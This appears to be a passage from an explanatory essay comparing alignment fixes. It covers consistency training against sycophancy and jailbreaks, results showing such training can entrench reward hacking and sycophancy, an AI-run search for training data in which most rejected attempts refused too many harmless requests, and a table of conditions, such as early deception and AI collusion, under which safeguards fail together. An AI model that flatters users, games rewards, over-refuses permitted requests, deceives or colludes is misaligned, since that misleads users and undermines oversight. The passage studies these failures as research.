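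Even so, a diagnosis would help little here, because answer matching does fairly well on both failures. On Gemini, it was the best of the three fixes for each. If sycophantic answers and successful jailbreaks were equally common and equally bad, choosing the best of the three fixes for each failure would beat using the best single fix for both by at most 4 percentage points on any of the five models.

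These figures don't include unnecessary refusals. Gemini originally answered 98% of a set of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. After jailbreak training, it answered 95% with activation matching, 73% with answer matching and 64% with preference optimisation. A developer who cares a lot about answering harmless requests might accept more jailbreaks and choose activation matching.

Irpan and colleagues argue that some alignment problems are best seen as consistency problems. This groups sycophancy with jailbreaks, though the terms used earlier would often put sycophancy under outer misalignment and jailbreaks under robustness. A developer can check whether a case is a consistency problem by removing the user's opinion, or the story around the request, and seeing whether the model then behaves well. The researchers did this for jailbreaks and trained only on requests that the model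 refused when asked plainly.

### When consistency makes a fault worse

If the model also behaves badly on the clean prompt, consistency training may teach it to misbehave more reliably. Suppose a model misbehaves on 40% of wrapped prompts. Training it to match its clean-prompt answers perfectly would lower that rate to 5% if it misbehaves on 5% of clean prompts, but raise it to 60% if it misbehaves on 60% of them.

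Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, come closest to producing the missing table. They gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was the ambiance shortcut from the restaurant reviews. The table below shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for four of the methods and for plain training on the model's own answers.

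| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Ambiance shortcut | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| Answer matching | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Choosing among varied answers | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Revising a first draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Plain training on own answers | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Activation matching reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs but sycophancy in only 2 of 20. A developer choosing between activation matching and leaving the model alone should use it for reward hacking but not for sycophancy, at least if these are the only effects that matter.

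The paper's breakdown by method gives average scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, of 28% after activation matching and 26% after answer matching, compared with about 52% after the other consistency methods. Guessing would score 25%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the breakdown by model gives much lower scores for some of those other runs too. A badly damaged model might be unable to carry out a hack or to notice that a user's arithmetic is wrong. Since the sycophancy test consisted of arithmetic problems, damage could explain part of both the hacking and the sycophancy results.

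Africa and Mani explain the conflict with the earlier study differently. They say their models were already sycophantic, so the answers to clean prompts often contained the fault. This is plausible in general, but their example of a clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

The researchers suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle faults, which change from one attempt to the next, and strengthens coherent ones. The sycophantic answers all followed much the same template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. If this explanation is right, developers could choose a fix by checking how stable the bad behaviour is, whatever its name. But they proposed it to explain their results and haven't yet used it to predict the result for a new fault.

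The same fault also responded differently in different models. Across the five methods that train a model on answers it has generated, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the version trained to follow instructions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, these methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, although they had usually reduced it in smaller models. Each combination of model and method was run only once, so the reversal needs replication. If it holds, developers can't tell from the name "reward hacking" alone whether to use these methods.

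### Treating ten failures together

Because a fix for one failure can worsen another, Chen and colleagues also searched for fixes to ten failures at once. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, using an early version that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet could choose only the training data, not the training method, and the researchers rejected attempts that significantly worsened any of the ten failures.

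After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data set had around 2,400 examples. The model trained on it scored 65% for alignment in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. The comparison somewhat favours the new data, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising the score on this audit, which covered only the ten chosen failures.

A single data set could contain several separate fixes, such as a few hundred examples against sycophancy and a few hundred against deception, with each group useless against the other failures. Even so, the result suggests that the fixes can coexist. A developer who can apply them all together, as in the earlier example of combining two fixes, has much less to gain from knowing which failure a model has.

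Chen and colleagues ran similar week-long searches on two open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using a somewhat different list of ten failures that included self-harm and child safety. In the larger model, 141 of 227 attempts improved all ten, compared with 116 of 340 in the smaller one. The gains were uneven. The winning attempt on the smaller model closed 54% of the gap on sexual content but only 9% on helping with harmful activities. A separate search for each failure might have done better on those that improved least, but the researchers didn't run such searches on these models.

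The main trade-off was between safety and helpfulness. The highest-scoring attempt on the smaller model scored 48, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The winning attempt scored 22. Of the 73 rejections, 69 were for excessive refusal.

### Do the fixes fail together?

A fix that works on many failures is convenient, but if we rely on it everywhere, a single weakness in it could leave us exposed to all of them. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether different fixes stop working under the same conditions.

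They imagine ten safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent a disaster. Each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is still one in ten, and the last nine add nothing.

Even a small overlap in what causes safeguards to fail matters. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and they fail independently, the chance of a disaster in which all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If some shared condition disables all ten 1% of the time, and they otherwise fail independently, that chance rises to about 1%, or 100 million times higher, even if each safeguard still fails only 10% of the time overall. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, but one without it would halve the risk even if it failed half the time.

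Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from people, from other AI systems, or from a supervisor weaker than the model. In debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering alters the concepts inside a network. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Iterated amplification builds up a system from tasks that people have broken into simpler parts. "Yes" in the table means the condition could defeat the technique.

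| Technique | Safety costs too much | Sudden or extreme capability gains | Early deception | AI systems collude | Emergent misalignment | Checking is as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker supervisor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
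| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Yes |

According to the paper's table, deception and collusion are not weaknesses of iterated amplification, but the text says the technique may be prone to both, so both are listed here as unclear.

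The three techniques based on feedback or weaker supervision share five weaknesses, so combining them gives less protection than combining three techniques with different weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, so in theory they are a better pair, but nobody knows whether they would work well together.

That common weakness is dangerous generalisation, which could defeat every technique except Scientist AI. It includes goal misgeneralisation, as in the agent that ignored the coin. A developer who diagnosed a failure as goal misgeneralisation would therefore have little reason to switch between the other six techniques. But Dung and Mai left out methods designed for new situations, such as the varied training levels that helped the coin agent. They also left out monitoring, which might catch a failure that training missed.

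Their table records judgements rather than measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. Experiments could test parts of it, and Irpan and colleagues happened to run one when they applied answer matching and activation matching to Gemini together. Across two sets of jailbreaks, 5.7% succeeded after answer matching alone and 38.1% after activation matching alone. If each fix had blocked its usual share of attacks independently, about 3.7% would have succeeded against the combination. Instead, 6.6% did, so adding activation matching gave no extra protection. The two fixes may fail on the same attacks, but the researchers suspect that answer matching dominated the training.
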